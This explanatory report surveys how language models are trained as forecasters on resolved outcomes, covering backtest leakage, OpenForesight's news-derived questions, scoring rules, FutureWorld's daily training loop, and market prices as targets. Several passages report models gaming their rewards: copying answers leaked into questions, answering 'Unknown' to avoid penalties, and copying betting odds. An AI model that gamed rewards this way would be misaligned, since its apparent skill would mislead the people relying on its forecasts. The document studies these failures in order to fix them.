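### What a backtest can establish

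All of these results come from backtests on questions that had already resolved. The two main runs also come from companies that stand to gain from good results. Benjamin Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, builds forecasting models for customers, and Mantic builds forecasting systems. Thinking Machines, which published Mantic's post, provides the training service that Mantic used.

A backtest of this kind is reasonably good at showing that training changed something. The model answers the same questions from the same evidence before and after training, so a flaw that helps both versions equally doesn't affect the difference between their scores. But some flaws help the trained version more. If the evidence contains traces of the outcome, a model rewarded based on outcomes will learn to look for them, and its higher score will look like forecasting skill.

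Such traces are a form of *leakage*, information about the outcome that reaches the model before it answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the evidence from leakage through what the model learned in training. The evidence leaks outcomes because search engines handle dates badly. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan", limiting results to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, which would happen only if the search engine's ranking reflected the pandemic. Another search returned a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Searches can also turn up other people's forecasts for the model to copy.

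If leakage lets a model half-remember an outcome, and this moves its forecast halfway from the probability it would otherwise have given to the truth, the squared error falls by three-quarters. Developers often check for leakage by comparing scores on questions from before and after the date when the model's training data ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check doesn't work. The study tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after that date, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which is the pattern developers take for leakage. This happens because models know more about the world shortly before their data ends, and that knowledge becomes less useful for later questions.

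Zhang and Stadie prove that no one can distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge of this kind using only forecasts and outcomes. A credible backtest therefore needs a comparison. One option is to check for a sudden jump in error exactly at the date the training data ends, which would suggest leakage because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to run a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes and check whether its scores change over time in the same way.

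Mantic's test has a more specific weakness. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model therefore practised on outcomes from the test period and the months after it, and some of its research summaries probably mentioned events covered by the test questions. The general models it beat did not have this exposure, because Mantic chose models whose knowledge ended before the tournament began. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, so it may have picked up few facts this way, but it could easily have learned how often things happened in 2025. The post does not mention removing overlapping questions. Paleka and colleagues hold that every training question should come before every test question.

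Mantic also chose the test questions. It considered using the more recent fall 2025 tournament but rejected it because its questions were worse at separating strong forecasters from weak ones. That is a sensible reason, but it means the result comes from a single quarter. Many outcomes in one quarter depend on the same few developments, so a model whose general leanings happen to suit the period can score well on dozens of questions. Testing over several periods would make such luck less likely.

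Live tests avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. Mantic's bot finished fourth of 173 in Metaculus' live tournament in spring 2026, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own analyses, notes that the bot may not have used the trained model in live tests. The combination with the 40% weight had not competed live.

In *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions*, Lightning Rod Labs concedes that backtests are "never perfect" and reports an August 2025 test on questions that had not yet been resolved. Foresight-32B, a later model trained on outcomes, had the best Brier score, calibration and profit of the language models in the test. The company's *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* reports that Foresight-32B's successor took first place on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark run by researchers at the University of Chicago. Every model there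 receives the same background information, so better searching cannot explain the lead. However, the company chose when to announce the result, and beating other firms' models does not show how much the outcome training contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same model in a live contest before and after the training.

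## Making training questions from old news

Training on outcomes takes thousands of settled questions, and people write too few of them. In both of the training runs just described, programs wrote most or all of the questions. Nobody had to wait for the answers, because the questions could be about events that had already happened but came after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends. For example, text that ends in June 2024 doesn't include the result of that November's American election, so a developer in 2025 can ask a model trained on it to forecast the winner and score the answer immediately.

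These questions can cover only events between the model's training cutoff and the present, because the model may remember how older events turned out. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, count this limit among the main obstacles to training forecasters on a large scale. They suggest adding older events that the model recalls poorly, and invented events. New models also have later cutoffs, which make many existing questions useless for training them, so a cheap way to make new questions is more useful than any one collection.

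### From 745,000 questions to 52,000

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a method for making training questions from old news. They used it to build OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 questions, and then trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, mostly on those questions.

To make the OpenForesight questions, researchers started with 248,321 English-language articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-v3 read each article and wrote up to three questions that the article answered. The questions ask for a short answer, usually a name or a place. Most questions on prediction markets have yes-or-no answers, which give even bad reasoning a good chance of earning a reward. One question made by this method asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime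 minister by 17 July 2025. It comes with background (a vote is scheduled), a source for the outcome (the parliament's announcement) and the form of the answer (a full name). The answer, taken from a Guardian live blog, is Yulia Svyrydenko.

A second language model, Llama-4-Maverick, did most of the checking, and most of the candidates failed:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
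| Drop those that the article doesn't clearly answer or that don't look forward | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop questions that give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop unsuitable types of answer, mainly numbers | 62,279 |
| Drop questions settled before 2024 | 52,183 |

The training set cost about $2,200 to make, or four cents per question. As a check, Chandak and colleagues gave another model each question and its source article, and the model found the expected answer 95% of the time. This confirms that the articles support the answers, but doesn't test whether the articles are accurate.

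Over 40% of the questions that reached the step for removing giveaways contained the answer in their own text, although the instructions to DeepSeek had forbidden this. The step looks minor in the table because it rewrote most of these questions and dropped few. To measure the effect, the researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on three versions of the data. With 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting. With 30,000 questions that no longer gave away the answer, it improved. With 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, it improved further in a third of the training steps. *Curating the Future*, the paper's later version, attributes the damage to shortcuts the model learned from the unfiltered questions. An outcome reward is the same whether the model copies an answer or forecasts it, but copying doesn't help with real questions about the future.

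The question about Ukraine still hints at its answer, because it implies that parliament will confirm somebody. This problem is severe in yes-or-no questions, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. In an earlier news-based set, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. They estimate that over 90% of the set's questions are overly specific in this way, and even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

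Asking for a name avoids most of this problem, because knowing that Ukraine will have a new prime minister does not reveal who it will be. But the model then gets no practice at judging whether the vote will happen. With training sets of equal size, short-answer questions improved Qwen3-8B on other short-answer questions but not on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues therefore added 2,000 Metaculus questions to the final training set.

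### Why the model learned to answer "Unknown"

A model that can give any answer needs a different scoring rule from one that only puts a probability on "yes". OpenForecaster gives one answer and the probability *q* that it is correct. A small language model compares the answer with the one from the article, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". The researchers' version of the Brier score, in which higher is better, is then

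1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

If an answer has a real chance *c* of being right and the model states a probability *q*, the expected score is 2*cq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *c*, so the model does best by stating the real chance, which gives an expected score of *c*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.01, barely more than the zero that the answer "Unknown" with a probability of zero always scores.

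The model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. It lost very little reward this way, but it stopped learning about those questions, because when all eight of its attempts at a question were "Unknown" with zero confidence, training had no better answer to reinforce.

Giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one had the opposite fault. The model found more right answers, but the reward did not depend on *q*, and the model's stated probabilities became so unreliable that its Brier score was negative, worse than if it had given every answer a probability of zero.

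Chandak and colleagues settled on the sum of the two rewards. The extra point for a right answer does not depend on *q*, so the best probability to report is still the honest one, but long shots are now worth trying:

| Real chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier score only | Expected reward, Brier score plus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% ("Unknown") | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
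| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Accuracy was higher than with either reward alone, and the Brier score was as good as with the Brier reward alone.

One question shows how the model's confidence changed during training. The question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Halfway through, its answer was still South Korea, at 60%, and later it was China, at 30%. All three answers were wrong, but the penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09 because the model was less confident in them.

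### How well OpenForecaster did

The main test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the release of the base model Chandak and colleagues trained. The questions came from five outlets that had supplied no training articles. OpenForecaster answered about a third of them correctly. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It also answered more questions correctly than the much larger Qwen3-235B, though fewer than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, a public forecasting benchmark, it had the highest accuracy of the models tested. All the models it was compared with are now more than a year old.

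The advantage was smaller on yes-or-no questions. On 449 such questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster beat several larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

Another test asked about events as late as 2028. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but a program can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Chandak and colleagues say that training reduced inconsistencies by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the averages in their detailed results show reductions of 15% and 4%. The model also became worse at one of the simplest checks, which is whether its probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%.

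Other researchers got less favourable results. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to compare it with their own method. On Polymarket events, the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.8%, but its Brier score, where lower is better, worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. Both measures improved on FutureX. The differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Ye and colleagues suggest that the method helped little because it trains a model on articles selected by someone else. When the model had to do its own research, it made 12.4 searches and other tool calls per forecast before training and 8.3 after.

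### Writing the question before knowing the answer

DeepSeek already had the answer when it wrote each OpenForesight question. Turtel and colleagues reversed this order in *Future-as-Label*. They froze a collection of news at a certain date, and a program used only those articles to write a yes-or-no question about something expected to happen later. This makes the wording less likely to hint at the outcome, but the resolver has to find the answer afterwards. The researchers used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the resolver and kept it unchanged throughout training.

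Language models seem to be fairly good at resolving questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote and resolved 1,499 questions. An experienced forecaster checked 100 of the resolutions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four wrong. This is in line with the 1–5% error rate that Paleka and colleagues cite for a similar resolver. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that their resolver could not settle with high confidence, which should remove some of the errors but also the hardest cases.

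The training set had 5,120 questions, about a tenth as many as OpenForesight. The model was Qwen3-32B and the reward was the log score. Turtel and colleagues tested it on 293 Metaculus questions and on 500 that they had made in the same way as the training set. Lower is better on both measures:

| | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, own questions | Calibration error, own questions |
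|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| After training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training roughly halved the model's calibration error on Metaculus questions and let it outperform a model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped much less, giving a Brier score of 0.239.

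But the untrained model scored barely better than it would have by answering 50% to every question. About 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions resolve Yes, and if these 293 were typical, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Roughly half of the improvement could therefore have come from learning that most events people ask about don't happen. The rest would require some skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

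Turtel and colleagues' claim that all the training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff is also uncertain, because Qwen3's developer has not published a cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the models for the date, the output was usually October 2023 or June 2024, but the company released the models only in April 2025. The test forecasts in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, so the model may have been trained on some of the outcomes. OpenForecaster's test is less likely to have this problem because it starts after the release.

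Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, builds forecasting models and sells training sets made with Future-as-Label. These sets, offered through *Foresight Data*, are made from news, company filings or customers' own emails and support tickets. The company has published the training data and model from the paper, so others can check the result.

### Leakage from searches and edited pages

Forecasting models need recent news. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, supplying relevant articles raised accuracy by 9–18%. But the articles can leak outcomes. Paleka and colleagues explain that search engines' date filters don't prevent this because publishers edit pages without changing the date, old articles appear beside new headlines and comments, and search engines often don't know when a page first went online.

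El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. For each of 393 settled Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened. A language model then read about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly indicated the outcome, and for 41% a page stated it outright. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

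One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2017 missile database that its publisher had kept updating through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always help, since one page marked as last updated in 2020 referred to Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal an outcome, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war.

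El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned a page stating the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages that strongly indicated or stated the outcome. They deliberately chose worst-case questions, so the average distortion in a backtest would be smaller.

Deleting the pages that reveal the outcome only partly solves the problem. Suppose an article wrongly predicted that a bill would fail, and its publisher later added that the bill had passed. A filter would delete the whole article, although someone forecasting at the time would have read the misleading version. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then looks like a better forecaster than it is, because the remaining evidence is less misleading.

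Chandak and colleagues took articles from Common Crawl's news archive, which saves copies month by month, instead of using a search engine. They gave the model only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date. These articles can still reveal the answer when newspapers report an event late. While preparing the test, they used a model with web search to find when each event had actually been settled. For about 30% of the questions, that date was more than a month away from the listed resolution date. They corrected the dates for the test but not for the training set, because of the cost. Some training questions may therefore have come with articles that contained the answer.

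For *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger archive of 18.8 million dated articles, which models can use to research 1,568 settled Polymarket events as if they were still open. They tested 12 models on 230 of the events, and research improved every model's Brier score. The best model scored 0.546, still worse than the market prices' 0.498. This is mildly reassuring about leakage, because a model that could often find the outcome in the archive should have beaten the market.

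The choice of questions can leak outcomes too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 backtest includes the question as already settled, the answer must be No. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set had resolved early in this way. Developers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, but this reduces the supply further.

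Leakage through a model's memory may be less common than leakage through web pages. A stated cutoff is only approximate. GPT-4o first answered that it had no information about a particular meeting, but it gave the correct date when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was a month later than the official one. However, Zhang and Stadie examined five models that the unreliable before-and-after comparison had flagged, and found no significant leakage around the cutoff. They expect any leakage to be worst for outcomes that surprised forecasters and that the training text covered heavily. Major news stories are often both surprising and heavily covered.

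### What newspapers supply

Because the questions come from news articles, editors help decide what the model practises on. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied 77% of the articles behind OpenForesight. Reuters and the Associated Press supplied none, because they block Common Crawl from copying their pages. Newspapers also rarely report on events that don't happen. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for autumn 2025, but no newspaper will report that figure, so no program will turn it into a question.

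The filters narrow the range further. People's names make up about 45% of OpenForesight's answers and places another 20%. Removing numerical answers cut the set by more than half, so the model got almost no practice at forecasting prices, vote shares or death tolls. Chandak and colleagues also left out questions that need long answers, because it is unclear how to grade them. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues excluded events that their news archive covered poorly. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that uses Chandak and colleagues' method with stricter standards, got only 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles.

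In these projects, the reward for an answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of it, but people's judgments about what is newsworthy and a language model's judgments about what is clear still determine which answers receive a reward at all. Questions with unclear outcomes are dropped because they cannot be resolved confidently, so the model is never penalised for overconfidence on them. Good calibration on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence that the model's probabilities can be trusted on the dropped ones.

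## Waiting for real outcomes in a live training loop

Backtests avoid the wait for outcomes, but the answer may already be in the model's memory or its search results. A developer can rule this out by asking about events that haven't happened yet. However, Ye and colleagues say in *Forecast-Dojo* that live questions make training impractical, because forecasts can't be scored until the event resolves and nobody can recreate a past day to try a newer model on it. FutureWorld, a training system from April 2026, keeps the wait short by asking only about the next day.

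### A day in FutureWorld

At eight each evening, FutureWorld releases 500 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes should be known the next day. About 2,000 candidate questions pass its filters for a typical business day. A program groups them by meaning and picks one from each group, which keeps any one subject from dominating.

The model being trained must search Google at least once before it gives a probability, and it makes four separate attempts at each question. Ordinary training code scores an attempt almost immediately, but FutureWorld saves each attempt in full, with its searches, results and final probability. The next evening it looks up the outcomes and gives each attempt a reward of minus its Brier score, or −1 if the attempt contains no valid probability. It then updates the model to make the better attempts at each question more likely.

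FutureWorld trained three small open-weight models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this way for eight days. It saved a copy of each model after every day of training and later gave all the copies the same questions, whose outcomes were due the next day. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and the calibration error gradually fell. Forecasts improved in most subjects. In a separate four-day run with the smallest model, training on more questions per day generally led to better forecasts.

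These gains are evidence that delayed rewards can work, but the test covered only one day's outcomes, and scores can vary a lot from day to day. When the developers tested six leading models on a harder set of daily questions, all six did much worse on the third of four days. Some of the smallest model's improvement may also have come from learning to format its answers correctly. Before training, it scored zero on a set of relatively simple questions, mostly because it did not follow the required format.

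The improvement in calibration is slightly surprising. FutureWorld uses GRPO and normalises the rewards within each group of four attempts. If that includes the usual division by the standard deviation, it should push forecasts towards 0% and 100% and make calibration worse. Eight days may have been too short for this effect to show.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Over five days, FutureWorld could not find an outcome on the first evening for an average of 35.65% of its questions. Some sources publish their figures a day or more late, and some events are postponed or cancelled. Waiting one more evening would have cut the missing share to 20%, but FutureWorld discarded these questions instead.

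That leaves about 322 scored questions a day. At this rate, matching the 52,183 questions in OpenForesight would take more than five months. A developer can also reuse old questions to compare two training methods, whereas a live loop has different questions every day.

Discarding questions with missing outcomes can harm calibration unless the outcomes are missing at random. Outcomes may be missing more often when the answer is No, because people usually report that an event happened but often don't report that it didn't. Suppose that 250 of 500 questions have the answer Yes, and that outcomes are missing for 70 of the Yes questions and 108 of the No questions. The model then trains on 180 Yes answers and 142 No answers, and learns to predict that such events happen 56% of the time instead of 50%.

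Human beliefs can also re-enter training through the model's web searches. FutureWorld's models could find prediction-market prices and betting odds online, and its developers acknowledge that such sites may give the models an advantage. The odds on the evening before an event are often a very good forecast, so a model's scores may improve partly because it gets better at copying them. A model that learned to rely on odds would have little else to base a forecast on when nobody was betting.

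### Why early results lean towards Yes

A developer who wants longer questions but quick rewards might ask about the next six months and train on whatever has resolved so far. This produces a serious bias. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within six months. Thirty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the period. A Yes can resolve as soon as the event happens, but a No can't resolve until the deadline:

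| Months since the questions opened | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Share of Yes among resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

After one month, a model trained on the resolved questions learns that such events always happen. The outcomes are all correct and the scoring rule is proper, but the questions that have scores by then are a biased sample.

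A steady supply of questions reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the developer opens 100 such questions at the start of every month. After a year, seven batches have reached their deadlines, with 210 Yes answers and 490 No answers. The five newer batches have so far produced only Yes answers, 75 in total. The training data therefore contains 285 Yes answers among 775 resolved questions, or 37%, when the true rate is 30%.

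Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check before the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then found the same effect in 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 had resolved Yes, because such questions can settle before their deadlines only if the event happens. Including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

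Other collections contain more questions that give away their own answers, and Paleka and colleagues put the share in one data set at 10% or more. Training on these questions makes the model overestimate how often events happen, even if it never learns to recognize the giveaway.

The remedy is to select questions by their scheduled closing date. In the example, the developer would use only the seven batches whose six months are over, which gives 210 Yes answers out of 700, the correct 30%. Early Yes answers can't be used until the deadline, so the developer loses the advantage of getting them sooner. FutureWorld largely avoids the problem because it chooses questions by when their outcomes are due.

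Counting every open question as a No would be just as wrong. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. Lehmann recounts that a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck in 2019 in an area where the survey had given a less than 10% chance of one above 6.7. Scoring only the earthquakes that have happened makes the forecasts look too low, but the forecasts for the quiet areas run until 2038. One workaround is to assume that the risk is the same every year. That assumption might be false, but it turns a 10% chance over 30 years into about 6% over the first 18, which observers could check in 2026.

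Lehmann prefers asking forecasters when an event will happen. A forecast that spreads probability over dates includes a forecast for the first month, and after a month all 100 questions in the example have an answer for that part, five Yes and 95 No. Mantic's model already forecasts ranges of dates, so a developer could score it in stages without favouring early events, though the model would learn only about the first month from the first score.

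Forecasts for the near future are also easier. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues had 12 models forecast the same events on several dates, using news available at the time. The average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. A model that trains only on tomorrow's events gets little practice forecasting from the thinner evidence available months ahead.

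*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against measuring the effect of a longer wait by grouping questions according to how long they actually took to resolve. The quick group then contains many events that happened sooner than anyone could reasonably have expected, and this alone makes its forecasts look too low.

### What 25 years of waiting revealed

Very few forecasts over ten years or more have been properly scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found past forecasting exercises hard to learn from, partly because many forecasts were too vague to judge. One of the better sources is a small side project to Philip Tetlock's study of experts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including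 secessions.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers once the last deadline had passed in 2022. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
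| Nuclear weapons: the true average rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: the true average rate for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The average rates are hard to beat because nobody could have known them in advance. Even so, the nuclear specialists' error over 25 years was only half that of the average rates. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over other forecasters, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly better than the average rate.

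Some forecasts over decades can be good, but we can't tell from the study how many. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance, and people spent only about a minute on each country. Extrapolating from three points in time, Tetlock and colleagues estimate that after just over 50 years the border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% to every question.

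The results also depend heavily on a few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list to become declared nuclear powers. The nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war over 25 years at 11%, while other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no nuclear war occurred, and would have scored worse if one had. Even 25 years of waiting gave only one outcome for that question, which is not enough to show whether the risk was 11% or 18%.

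A long wait also leaves more room for argument about what counts. The researchers concede that some of the original wording did not settle every case. If they had counted events on the border between China and India as a change, the average error of the 25-year border forecasts would have risen from 0.15 to 0.17. That increase is about as large as the forecasters' whole advantage over predicting the average rate.

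### Why a ten-year question can't train today's model

Developers replace leading models within months. OpenAI's o1 was a strong forecaster in early 2025, but a ten-year question asked then would not resolve until 2035.

Saving o1's answer until 2035, as FutureWorld saves its attempts overnight, would not help much. Reinforcement learning makes the better of a model's own attempts more likely, and a model from 2035 would probably never write what o1 wrote. The developer could ask the new model the old question instead, but its training text would cover most of the ten years and might well include the answer. A fair ten-year backtest requires a model whose training text ends at least ten years ago.

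A developer can instead train on questions that resolve soon and hope that the skill carries over to longer-range ones. The long-range study offers slight support, because in the subject where specialists did better from the start, their accuracy also declined more slowly. But this evidence comes from only one of the study's two subjects, and from people rather than language models.

Short forecasts can also be combined into long ones. If an event has the same chance *f* every year, and the years are independent, its chance over *T* years is

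1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A constant yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. Most people in Tetlock's study who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this calculation implies. A program could do the arithmetic, so a developer could train a model on the yearly risks without waiting a decade. But the calculation fails if the risk changes, and one-year outcomes reveal little about a change that begins in year six. The other way to shorten the wait is to reward the model for matching something available before the outcome, such as a market price recorded after the forecast.

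## Substitutes for outcomes that come late

A market price is available for any question that people are betting on, no matter how far away the deadline is. It is also usually a good forecast. In the backtests on Polymarket events, prices were more accurate than the trained models.

A price is also a less noisy target than an outcome. It takes hundreds of outcomes to tell a correct forecast of 70% from a mistaken one of 60%. If the market price is *m*, the developer can instead use

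reward = −(*p* − *m*)²

With a price of 70%, this ranks the two forecasts correctly on the first question. But it is the simplest judgment target with the traders' belief in place of the rater's. Traders have money at stake, so they have a stronger reason to be right, but the model still gets the most reward for matching what they think. If the price is 60% and the real chance is 70%, the model learns to forecast 60%. Random errors in prices tend to cancel out over many questions, but the model learns any consistent ones. Xu and colleagues warn of errors from thin trading and from herding, in which traders follow each other.

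### Levy's experiments with prices

Amit Levy compared probabilities and outcomes as targets in his 2025 Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Nobody knows the true probability of a political event, so he began with a simulation. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage, so that a problem with the answer 40 stood for an event with a 40% chance. He then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, in three ways and measured how often it gave the correct answer:

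| What the reward depended on | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the answer itself, as if the true probability were known | 0.75 |
| Closeness to 100 or 0, drawn at random with that probability | 0.65 |
| Only the format of the reply | 0.675 |

The model therefore seemed to learn nothing useful from outcomes. The 0.65 is an average over several runs with a standard deviation of 0.025, so it could be lower than the format-only result by chance, but the gap to 0.75 is four standard deviations. Results also varied with the coin flips, and in one run the model trained on outcomes did almost as well as the one trained on true probabilities.

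Levy then used Polymarket prices as stand-ins for true probabilities. He took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no markets and had another language model write a short news summary for each. The reward was *m* ln *p* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*), which is the log score a forecaster would expect if the market's probability were correct. Higher is better, and a model that matched a price of 70% would score −0.61. These are the average scores on the last 128 questions, which the models had not yet trained on:

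| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | |

The small models ended up closer to the market than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two runs of the 7B model differed widely. Larger models did no better than smaller ones after training, probably because the short summaries limited them all. One summary wrongly stated that the ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down before a July 2025 deadline, and a trained model put the probability of that breakdown at 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models.

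These scores measure agreement with traders, not accuracy. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses a similar measure for unresolved questions, replacing the Brier score with the squared difference between the forecast and the market price. If the price is 60% and the real chance is 80%, a model that predicts 80% gets a penalty of 0.04, and one that copies the price gets none.

Levy also tried training on real outcomes, using settled questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold. The models ended up answering 50% to everything, which he attributed to noise. But in a note added to the thesis in October 2026, he concedes that his outcome-based results are weakened by a flaw in the reward, because he had kept GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards.

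This flaw biased the arithmetic comparison against outcomes. When the target is a fixed number, the closest answer in a group is always the best one, and division changes only the size of its advantage. When outcomes are random, division also changes which answer scores highest on average. The flaw is a less convincing explanation for the models that answered 50%, because division usually pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

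Outcome training has worked elsewhere, so noise can be overcome. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model learned to research prediction-market questions on its own. Its accuracy rose, its calibration error fell by 31%, and it made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8.

By August 2026, Levy had gone back to training on real outcomes. Training on prices had quickly improved his models on heavily traded questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to others. He suspects that the models had learned to look for existing forecasts, which are scarce for questions that few people discuss. He then trained a larger model on outcomes, using research tools that hid later information, and saw large gains. Because he changed the model and the tools as well as the target, his results don't show how much the return to outcomes contributed.

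### Mixing prices with outcomes, or using neither

Lee and colleagues expect a model trained only on prices to struggle to beat the market, and suggest using prices alongside outcomes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes such a method for company takeovers. When a deal is announced, the training target is a weighted average of the eventual outcome (70%) and the market's probability a week later (30%). The market's weight fades to zero as the deal nears its end. If the market's probability of failure is 10% and the deal fails, the first target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%.

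The training target can be a mixture that gives the outcome a weight of 0.7 and the market's probability a weight of 0.3. If the market's probabilities are right on average, so is the mixture, and the variance that the outcome adds to the target falls by about half, because 0.7² = 0.49. If the market is wrong, only 30% of its error enters the target. The developer still has to wait for the outcome before computing the target.

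*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes training on questions that resolved only after training had finished. This kept the model from finding the answers online, but it also meant the outcomes could not affect its reward. The alternative named in the title is a rubric, a set of written criteria for grading the model's work. A rubric provides an immediate reward and can credit good research behind an unlucky forecast, but it makes the training target depend on someone's idea of good forecasting.

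### Predicting another group's forecast

Some questions have no market, and for others the outcome will never be known. Nobody can observe how many people would have died in 2020 under a policy the government didn't adopt. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is.

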